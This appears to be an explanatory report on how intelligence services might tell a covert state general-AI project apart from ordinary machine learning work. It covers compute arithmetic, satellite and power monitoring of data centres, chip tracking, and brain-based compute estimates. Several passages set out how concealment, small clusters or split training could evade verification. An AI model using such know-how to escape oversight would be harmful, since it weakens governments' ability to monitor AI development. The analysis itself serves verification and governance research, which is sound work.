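# Telling a covert general-AI effort apart from ordinary machine learning work

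## What analysts would be looking for, and why ordinary work resembles it

General AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual tasks, including new ones, without a separate design for each. Several companies and governments are openly working toward it. A covert effort has the same goal, but its backers hide its existence or purpose from other states. An intelligence service that fears such an effort has to distinguish it from the many firms, universities and ministries that buy similar chips, hire similar people and run similar software for other purposes.

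Suppose an office building on the edge of a large city houses 300 AI chips (the specialised processors used for modern machine learning) and a dozen researchers, none of whom has published a paper since starting there. The building draws roughly 300 kilowatts, day and night.

From across the street, an observer could not tell whether the tenant was a trading firm, a drug company, or a group working on general AI for a government. Trading firms train models on years of price data, recruit physicists and mathematicians, and forbid publication, because a trading signal that everyone knows soon stops earning money. A drug company might be training a model to predict which molecules bind to a protein, and keeping quiet until its patent lawyers have finished. A government that wants general AI before its rivals might have researchers testing new learning methods, and would want to hide the work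 from those rivals.

An indicator is an observable fact that analysts take as a sign that a covert effort exists. The chips, the silence and the steady power draw are all weak indicators, because a covert effort would probably show them. None of them is diagnostic, meaning much likelier if the effort exists than if it does not. Reporting the drug company to ministers as a secret state programme would be a false alarm, and recording the government project as a trading firm would be a miss. Lowering the threshold for suspicion reduces misses but increases false alarms. Since real covert efforts are presumably very rare, even a fairly good indicator will mostly flag tenants doing ordinary work.

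### Four questions in one

To judge whether a building houses a secret AGI project, analysts have to answer four questions: whether people there are doing machine learning, whether they are training models or only running them, whether the goal is general AI, and whether somebody is hiding the work. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

The easiest question to answer is whether the building does machine learning at all. Machine learning produces programs whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a computer adjusts to fit data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Sales and customs records are the most direct evidence, because apart from some scientific simulation there are few other reasons to order AI chips by the hundred. Electricity use is weaker evidence, because other sites draw power as steadily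 as a data centre does. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI treaties, lists several, including cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigeration-heavy buildings and round-the-clock factories.

Analysts would also look at the kind of work the chips are doing. Training adjusts a model's parameters using data, while inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both use compute, the amount of calculation, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. "Compute" can also mean the hardware that does the calculation. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. At that rate, 300 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten days but would need more than two and a half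 years to reach 10²⁵, the scale at which OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

Power readings over time and the traffic between chips both help to distinguish training from inference, since chips in a large training run exchange results constantly while chips doing inference can work in small groups. This is called workload classification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is likely to be difficult from outside measures such as power draw when a well-resourced state is trying to defeat it, and easier if inspectors get even temporary access to the code. Even a firm finding that chips are being used for training would be of limited help, because trading firms and drug companies also train models.

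Measurements of the hardware cannot show what a model is for, because the chips carry out the same multiplications whether the model is learning about share prices, protein shapes or the whole internet. Analysts have to learn a team's aims from people and documents, which can reveal the data it collects, the tests it sets its models, the skills it hires for and the case it made to its funders. The data are probably the most telling, since a model trained only on molecular structures will not turn out to be general. But a trading firm may also train on news and ordinary prose, and its data then look much like those of a general-AI effort.

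Concealment and a general aim often occur separately. In 2017 a Chinese national laboratory led by the search company Baidu announced that it would build a research platform for general AI, as Hannas, Chang and colleagues record in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Beijing also has an institute with "general artificial intelligence" in its name. Both are open about their general aim. The trading firm, by contrast, has a narrow aim but is very secretive, solely to keep its work from competitors. Evidence of concealment might be a mismatch between what an organisation claims to do and what it buys, purchases made through intermediaries, or occasionally a person who talks. An organisation hiding its work from competitors discloses about as little as one hiding it from foreign governments, so analysts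 have difficulty telling the two apart.

A project is a covert general-AI effort only if it aims at general AI and is concealed from other states. Satellite pictures and meter readings are least useful for detecting these two features.

### What counts as general

Hannas and his co-authors set out to learn who in China was taking steps toward general AI, and they first had to define it. They reject the term "AGI". They think it ties the goal to the human mind and brings in feelings, consciousness and morality, none of which a capable machine necessarily needs, so an observer who expects something human may overlook a programme with a different aim. They prefer "general AI", by which they mean broadly capable AI that functions autonomously in novel circumstances. They point out that the Chinese term already puts "general" in front of "artificial intelligence", which leaves open whether the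 result resembles a person.

Hannas and colleagues still had no list of things to watch for after changing the name. Analysts who search for nuclear or chemical weapons can start from known materials and facilities. For general AI, Hannas and colleagues write, "there is no consensus on the goal and no precedents to provide guidelines". They also see no metric for progress toward it and no clear line between AI and what people choose to call advanced AI. So for a prototype warning system, they used general signs of progress and lists of keywords instead.

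Researchers might take at least five routes to general AI. The mainstream one, which includes today's large models, is to write algorithms that emulate intelligent behaviour. Others are to copy the brain, to rerun something like evolution at high speed, to accept forms of machine intelligence that owe nothing to humans, and to join people and computers through implanted interfaces. The brain-copying route matters most to an analyst. Brain-like AI borrows the learning principles of the brain, and some of its supporters expect it to need far less compute than today's large models. If they are right, a group taking this route would be a real neuroscience laboratory, perhaps with an electron microscope and very few chips. Nobody knows whether they are right, and if they are wrong, an intelligence service that watches neuroscience laboratories is wasting its time.

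The word "general" has also become much less useful as a filter since 2022. Hannas and colleagues' example of software growing broader at that time was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that people had used for customer service, therapy, disinformation and fiction. By late 2026, commercial models write software, draft contracts and work through research mathematics, and people in the field disagree about whether some of them already count as general AI. Generality used to distinguish a handful of unusual projects, but it now describes a product that a bank licenses for its help desk. Most of the industry says it wants broadly capable models, so a team that says the same doesn't stand out.

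So a service presumably fears only general AI that is well ahead of anything on the market and under a rival state's sole control. Being well ahead is a matter of degree, so a threshold is needed, and most proposals base it on training compute. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training outright above a set quantity of FLOP. The strictest puts the limit at 10²⁴ and the two loosest at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The 300 chips in the office building could cross the strictest limit in a little over three months but would need more than 250 years to cross the loosest. People who have thought seriously about the danger therefore disagree on whether the building could matter at all. In any case, a compute limit would do little about brain-like AI if supporters of that approach are right.

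### Who might run a hidden project

The search also depends on who is hiding the work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how governments could check compliance with a treaty that halts the development of superintelligent AI. He considers three kinds of actor, all potential violators of the ban.

Scher describes three kinds of actor. The first is a secret state programme, a Manhattan Project for AI. It would be very good at security and might have data centres that no outsider knows about, and the people whose job is to check might not know the programme exists. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is excellent at AI, well known and generally law-abiding. The third is rogue academics and researchers with little money, perhaps driven by ideology. Scher expects them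 to make progress slowly or through some wholly new approach, if at all.

These actors pose different problems. An established developer's location is known, as is the fact that it trains models, and it may say publicly that it wants to build general AI. Auditors or automated reviews of its code could check whether it is also doing undeclared work. With a state programme, the hard part is learning that it exists. Scher draws the same distinction between a known party that agrees to inspection and a project that must first be detected. The small group is difficult for another reason, because its members may not know whether their idea leads anywhere.

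His scheme needs some adjusting for an intelligence service that has no treaty to enforce. Without a ban, a company that trains a very large model breaks no rule, and it would interest the service mainly if a government were running a hidden project inside it. An academic who works alone and tells nobody is not obviously hiding from foreign states either. Only the secret state programme clearly fits the definition of a covert effort. The building with 300 chips could house all or part of such a programme, but it could equally house the small group.

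Researchers are scarcer than chips, which makes them somewhat easier to track. Scher puts the number relevant to the most advanced AI at thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. An intelligence service could in principle keep track of that many people and notice when twelve of them go quiet, although they might have joined a trading firm, since such firms recruit many of the same people. This advantage may not last, because Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research. Once they can, a hidden project needs compute but hardly any experts. Analysts could then no longer assume that inference is harmless, since chips running a finished model could be doing the research.

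### How much ordinary work there is

Surveys find that many businesses use AI, but most of the figures have little to do with building it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites a Census Bureau survey in which 22 per cent of American businesses were using AI at the end of July 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that in the latest round it was 39.7 per cent in the information sector and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance. In the European Union, 20 per cent of enterprises used AI in 2025, most commonly to analyse written language, according to Eurostat data in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

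The Census survey counts a firm as using AI if it does so "in any business function", so a plumber who has a chatbot write his invoices qualifies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper built on the same survey, finds that 57 per cent of American firms using AI use it in three or fewer functions. The totals also depend on the method. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a figure of 18 per cent of firms from one survey and 78 per cent from another that weights firms by employment. Most of these businesses presumably rent somebody else's finished model, run it on somebody else's chips and train nothing, so analysts don't need to examine them one by one.

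Far fewer organisations train models, though how many fewer depends on what counts as training. Adapting an existing model to a new task adjusts its parameters, often takes only a chip or two, and is very common. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reported having 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). TheCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) reports that public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,448 derivatives, and 180 to 210 more appear each day, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. Original models are much scarcer. *The ATOM Report* (2026) follows about 1,500 mainline open language models.

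The numbers shrink again with scale. Training above 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026). *Data on AI Models*, from the research group Epoch AI, attributes over half of the known large-scale models to American developers, a quarter to Chinese developers, 45 to the European Union and 41 to Britain, so the world total is somewhere in the hundreds. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found just over 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate projection, it expects the number above 10²⁶ FLOP to rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

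All of these counts include only published or announced models, so they omit the trading firm's and the drug company's. A small covert effort would resemble private, unpublished training on a few hundred chips, and there seems to be no good count of that work.

Counts of data centres and chips give a rough idea of how many places could hold a covert effort. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and 335 to 1,325 that draw more than 10. The office building, at 0.3 megawatts, belongs to the first group, most of which probably has nothing to do with AI. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill more than 3,000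 buildings like the office building, and there is no reason to think that more than a very few of those, if any, would hold a covert effort.

Opinions differ on how much an intelligence service could do about this. Some think the small building is a distraction, because a serious effort would need enough chips to be detectable by its scale. Koopmanschap and Barten do find that sites with 10,000 or more chips are mostly detectable when nobody is trying to conceal them. Others reply that a small effort can matter and cannot be told apart from any other research group. In one study that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations took fewer than eight H100s, which he calls "effectively undetectable". Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors who can enter a data centre and count what is there can often make up for remote methods that do not work yet. Others worry most about the drug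 company, because with so many innocent tenants, false alarms could do more harm than a missed project. Even Scher, who wants a halt, warns that the tools for enforcing one could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

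## The view that a serious effort is too large to pass as ordinary work

Some people consider the small office building a distraction because they think a government that wants general AI before its rivals will have to train a model at least as large as those companies already sell. That takes tens of thousands of chips, as much electricity as a town uses, rows of outdoor cooling machines and a year or more of construction. Trading firms, drug companies and universities rarely need anything like it, and much of it is visible from above. If this view is right, analysts could ignore nearly every organisation that trains models and concentrate on a short list of very large sites.

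### The arithmetic of one large run

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. To match that in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a covert effort would need chips that together carry out 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for an H100 assumes a peak of about 10¹⁵ and 40 per cent use, because chips in a large run spend time waiting for data. At that rate, the effort would need about 145,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the computing equipment would draw about 200 megawatts.

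The site would also need power to cover cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents how the group estimates the size of data centres, normally adds 20 per cent for the largest cloud companies and 40 per cent for everyone else, so the whole site would draw 240 to 280 megawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the site would cost nearly $8 billion to build and equip.

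Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. If the chips reached only 30 per cent of their peak, the run would need 193,000 of them. The peak of 10¹⁵ is for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, so using them could halve both the number of chips and the power. The 100 days are also a choice, and a project willing to wait a year would need 40,000 chips and about 55 megawatts, or perhaps half that with 8-bit numbers.

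However, the calculation covers one successful run and leaves out the experiments and failures before it. The largest runs also keep growing. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s.

The table below compares the run with a hypothetical university cluster and three real sites, assuming that every H100 or equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The figures for two of the sites come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*. The third is Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest known, which Epoch AI put at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Its chip count follows from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

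| Site | H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical university cluster | 500 | 0.7 MW | 79 years |
| Huawei, Horinger (China) | 81,000 | 170 MW | 6 months |
| The run described above | 145,000 | 200 MW | 100 days |
| Google, Omaha (United States) | 199,000 | 237 MW | 73 days |
| Colossus 2 (United States) | about 1.2 million | 946 MW | under 2 weeks |

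The university cluster clearly could not do this. The Chinese site also uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 at Omaha. A rival that had to use Huawei's chips would therefore need roughly 300 megawatts for the same run, which would make it somewhat easier to detect.

### What satellites can show

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI's analysts look for these cooling units, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Many buildings have one of these features, but warehouses and factories seldom have all three.

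To estimate a site's power from a picture, the analysts count the cooling units and estimate each one's capacity from the number and size of its fans. They do this with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They divide the total by a factor that allows for heat from other equipment to get the power of the computers, then infer the number of chips from what the site's owner has been buying. For one building at Google's Omaha site, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

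That was one of two cases in which Epoch AI could check its estimate against the true cooling capacity, and both estimates were nearly exact. Where it had only some other reference figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. These results make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as much as double or half the estimate, and Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time. It has also made at least one large mistake, at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

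For the example run, a factor of 1.4 in either direction means a site of 145 to 280 megawatts with 100,000 to 200,000 chips. That range is too wide to show whether the owner had stayed under a treaty limit, but analysts could easily distinguish the site from a university's.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in more detail. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it isn't a fully independent check. The first site is a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. The images were a better guide to progress than the press releases, although Khazna may have meant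 something else by "steel structures".

The second site is the original Colossus in Memphis, which holds 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimates of its power, based on the cooling equipment, range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure is 300. The images were more useful for counting gas turbines. xAI had permits for 15, and photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. This is the closest either study comes to detecting undisclosed activity by an owner, but the site's location was already well known.

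Finding an unknown site is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to the task because the buildings can look too generic, and it warns that smaller data centres may sit inside existing commercial buildings with no distinctive features. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows little more than two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Epoch AI usually starts from an announcement, a news story or another group's database. After the *New York Times* reported on a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI found them by searching the county for cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. It sometimes finds sites by accident, as when a search for a Meta data centre in Ohio turned up two belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. A covert effort would not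 announce its sites, and neither group tested its method on an owner who was trying to hide.

An intelligence service would have better pictures and more of them. It would also have time to look, since large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Thermal images might help as well. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can resolve heat to 3.5 metres. The Federation's author thinks this would probably reveal useful detail at data centres, but leaves the testing to others.

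### Electricity, chips and money

Records of electricity supply can confirm how large a site is. In Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations at Colossus, an 8-megawatt one and a planned 150-megawatt one. The Federation's author saw a third substation about the size of the planned one and inferred another 150 megawatts, which matched the extra supply the utility said xAI had requested. A rival's utility is unlikely to disclose such figures. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a government could get grid data through espionage, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices, and convert the energy into a rough number of FLOP.

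The example run would use about 490 gigawatt-hours over its 100 days. An analyst who saw that figure could estimate that the run used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only after establishing that AI chips had used the electricity. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer to track chips, partly because electricity has so many other uses.

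Chip sales give an estimate of total AI computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 count that covers five chip suppliers and is based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. The example run would need about 1 per cent of that total. Individual chips are harder to trace. If about a million remained unaccounted for, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, they would be enough for nearly seven such runs at once.

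Outsiders can also estimate the most chips a rival could make. Huawei's output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. This calculation helps a government judge who is likely to win an open race, but it's much less useful for finding a hidden project. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and 11 per cent of even that would be 165,000 to 220,000 chips, more than the example run needs.

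Customs data, by contrast, can point to a place. Wasil and colleagues would look for a sudden rise in imports of AI chips to a region, well beyond what the known data centres there need. Such a mismatch would be a good reason to direct a satellite at the region. But customs data leave out chips that a country makes for itself, so they become less informative as its own industry grows. Banks could also flag very large purchases, such as those for a site costing nearly $8 billion, but a government paying its own companies need not send the money through a bank that reports to anyone else.

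### What a state can learn without the other side's help

In arms control, "national technical means" are satellite pictures and other remote collection that doesn't need the consent of the observed state. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include trade records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They call these methods a valuable starting point that could plausibly detect large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy, imports and payments, but consider them weak against violations in software and "concerted attempts at concealment". These judgements are informed opinion based on published literature and informal interviews with experts, not on trials.

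Harack, Trager and colleagues, in a group led from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025). They think a state acting alone can learn the "broad shape" of what another is doing, including its investments in compute and power, and that this is important for stopping states from getting away with undeclared sites. They consider such intelligence-gathering of limited use for learning what the chips are computing. Spies and hackers may obtain important secrets, but probably not reliable, continuing access to the details of everything that runs in a rival's data centres. This limit would hold in good conditions too, although the group deliberately plans for bad ones, such as rapid progress in algorithms, an approach some readers will find too gloomy.

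Baker and colleagues are more sceptical of satellites. They list aerial images and open-source information among 15 supplementary methods that, even when done well, are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They rate national intelligence work more highly, as one of six main layers of verification, because states have decades of practice at it and can do it without permission, though they describe its effectiveness as unclear. They also say that spreading training over many smaller sites weakens the signal from each. They still see some value in satellites, because hiding a data centre from them would probably cost more and involve more people, any of whom might talk.

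All three studies are about verifying an agreement. Such an agreement could require states to declare their large data centres, and an undeclared one would then be evidence of a violation. Without a treaty, an intelligence service has no declarations to compare with its pictures, so when it finds a new 200-megawatt site, it still has to work out what the site is for.

### Large sites with ordinary tenants

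Size shortens the list a great deal. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 per cent of the world's AI compute in December 2026 (90 per cent confidence interval, 30 to 79 per cent). If unlisted sites use about as much power per unit of compute, the world total is probably between 26 and 68 gigawatts. That is enough for at most about 280 sites as large as the one in the example, and the real number must be well below that, because some sites are far larger and a great deal of compute is in small ones. An intelligence service can look closely at 280 sites, but not at the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres in the earlier estimate.

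Epoch AI's database is least complete where a Western intelligence service would most need it. It consists mostly of American sites and omits many data centres below 100 megawatts. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which maps an older Epoch AI dataset, places 77.6 per cent of listed computing capacity in the United States and 10.8 per cent in China. The map includes only 482 clusters with confirmed locations and performance, so these shares may partly reflect which countries' companies talk about their data centres.

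The listed sites also have many ordinary uses. The 99 sites average about 206 megawatts, so a site of 240 to 280 megawatts would be a little above average but would not stand out. Epoch AI's *Data centers* defines an AI data centre as one that may be used to experiment on models, train them or deploy them. A site answering chatbot questions for millions of paying customers needs the same kinds of chips, chillers and substations as one training a secret model. Cloud companies' arrangements for renting chips to other firms are often secret, and even for Google's site at Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". Many sites also do work other than AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than a gigawatt of capacity, of which about 500 megawatts is for AI.

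Military computing is probably the hardest case. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI for sensitive purposes. A defence ministry that runs finished models to sort satellite pictures would want to guard and fence its data centre and avoid publicity, and from above the site could look just like a covert general-AI effort. An intelligence service that treated every large, guarded, unexplained site as a covert effort would mostly find ordinary military computing.

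A large site needs a believable explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's claimed activities fit its aims, and give the example of a big AI company that says it used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations. Few organisations could explain 145,000 chips as easily as a trading firm explains 300. The check fails when an organisation can truthfully give the same explanation as dozens of other companies, such as renting chips to customers, and a government might well put its project inside a company like that. The chips at Omaha could finish the example run in 73 days without any change to the cooling towers.

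The American government already has this problem with China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using its compute without better tracking of chips, for example by requiring sellers to identify their customers. Knowing the customer would narrow down the possible uses more than counting chillers can, but it wouldn't reveal the customer's aims either.

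Any fixed size threshold for suspicion will also go out of date quickly. The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, 200 megawatts would have been about the record in late 2024 and was roughly a fifth of it by September 2026. A service could raise its threshold as the industry grows, but a covert effort need not grow at the same pace, especially if brain-like AI or small experiments matter more than the size of the final run.

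## The view that a small effort would look like any other research group

A short list of very large sites helps an intelligence service only if general AI needs a very large training run. Some researchers doubt that it does. The human brain learns to do most intellectual tasks on about 20 watts, so they expect that somebody will eventually get similar results from hardware that thousands of companies and universities already own. Such a covert effort would fit into the office building with 300 chips.

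### What the brain suggests about hardware

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that general AI will come from a learning algorithm nobody has found yet. He thinks large language models, which learn mostly by imitating human text, will never become general AI. His evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units. He believes the cortex starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything it knows. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved to do. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core.

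He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. His figures are loose, since the run would take about two months at the rate assumed earlier for an H100, but a service would have as much trouble finding ten chips whether they ran for two weeks or two months. He calls a cluster of that size "all-but-impossible to track or govern".

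The figures build on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith talked to more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a second would be enough to match the brain's performance. He gave most weight to a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between brain cells, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

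Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the probability that the job needs more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. All his figures assume that the right software already exists, and writing it may be very hard.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, lowers the estimate. He prefers the lower figure for the number of synapses and allows 1 FLOP for each signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what one high-end gaming card could do in 2023. He thinks even this is too high, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not need to imitate its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, and would take vastly longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator to do it. He therefore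 divides the estimate by perhaps another 100, though he admits he does not justify that number. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level system, assuming that people had already known how to build such a system for about three years.

Commenters on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* object that Byrnes overlooked memory. A chip has to fetch stored connections before it can calculate with them, and one commenter calculates that fetching 10¹⁴ of them fast enough would take about 100 gaming cards. Another, an engineer who works on AI hardware, estimates 960 data-centre chips and perhaps $50 million, because the connections would fill 68 terabytes. Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first put it at no more than about 10 gigabytes, then raised that to 100 after a reader reminded him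 of people who have memorised thousands of books. The hardware estimates differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, but even 960 chips would draw only a little over a megawatt.

### Thirty years of learning in 113 days

Those estimates are for running a human-level system. Training one requires a separate calculation and has a larger effect on whether a covert effort could stay small.

Suppose that 10¹⁵ operations a second match a brain, and that a system needs as much experience as a person gets in 30 years, or about 950 million seconds. Training would then take roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. A cluster of 256 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak carries out about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it would finish in 113 days, drawing about 0.4 megawatts. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* puts the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000, which implies less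 than $700,000 for the whole run.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption, so the table below repeats the calculation for the low and high ends of Carlsmith's plausible range, for Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴, and for the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thinks is unlikely to be needed.

| Operations a second to match a brain | FLOP for 30 years | Time on 256 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 113 days |
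|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | about a day | 3 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 11 days | 26 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 113 days | 256 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 31 years | 25,600 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | over 300,000 years | 256 million |

Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the human brain includes both 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 10¹³, a graduate student could do the training on a computer under a desk, but at 10¹⁷ it would need a 36-megawatt site, before cooling, which is much harder to overlook.

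The example also assumes that a computer can compress one learner's experience. Because 113 days is about a hundredth of 30 years, the cluster would have to run one learner a hundred times faster than a person, or run a hundred learners side by side and merge what they learn. Byrnes expects a speed-up of at least a hundredfold from a mixture of both, plus some savings from cutting out human inefficiency. This might not work. Each parallel learner would have less than four months of experience, so the example fails if later lessons depend on earlier ones in a way that only a long single life can supply. Speeding up one learner is also limited, because a real laboratory bench cannot run a hundred times faster as a simulated world can.

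Memory could also become a much bigger problem. If one learner at human speed really needs 960 chips, a hundred separate learners would need nearly 100,000, and the project would again require a very large site. Learners that shared one set of stored connections would need far fewer chips.

Training compute also depends on how much experience a system needs. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with the estimate of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. At Karnofsky's ratio, a system that ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second would need around 10³¹ FLOP of training, or about 20,000 times as much as Grok 4. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap and attributes it to different algorithms. He may be right,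 but the low-compute case depends on it, and nobody has built the algorithm that would show whether the human ratio applies to machines.

Finally, the 113 days cover a single successful run. A team that needed 30 full-size attempts would spend more than nine years on the same cluster, although it could presumably settle many questions with shorter runs.

### How much hardware past discoveries took

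The evidence is better for ordinary machine learning, where researchers have published a long series of discoveries and usually described the hardware they used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) collects 36 of these discoveries. Scher, who like Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied on this study when he called small clusters undetectable.

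He chose techniques that two leading open models had used, rather than techniques that researchers often cite. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer grew out of a trading firm, and he included techniques they had inherited from three earlier models. All 36 techniques concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. For each one, he went back to the original paper, estimated the compute used to train every model the researchers had trained for it, and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips they used. Some papers gave too little information, and the researchers filled some of the gaps by correspondence.

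Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of calculation because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics and needed no long training run to show that they worked. They could still need a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for training very large models across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

One entry on the list is the transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all of today's language models use. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. All their reported experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, and a single H100 could repeat them in a little over a day.

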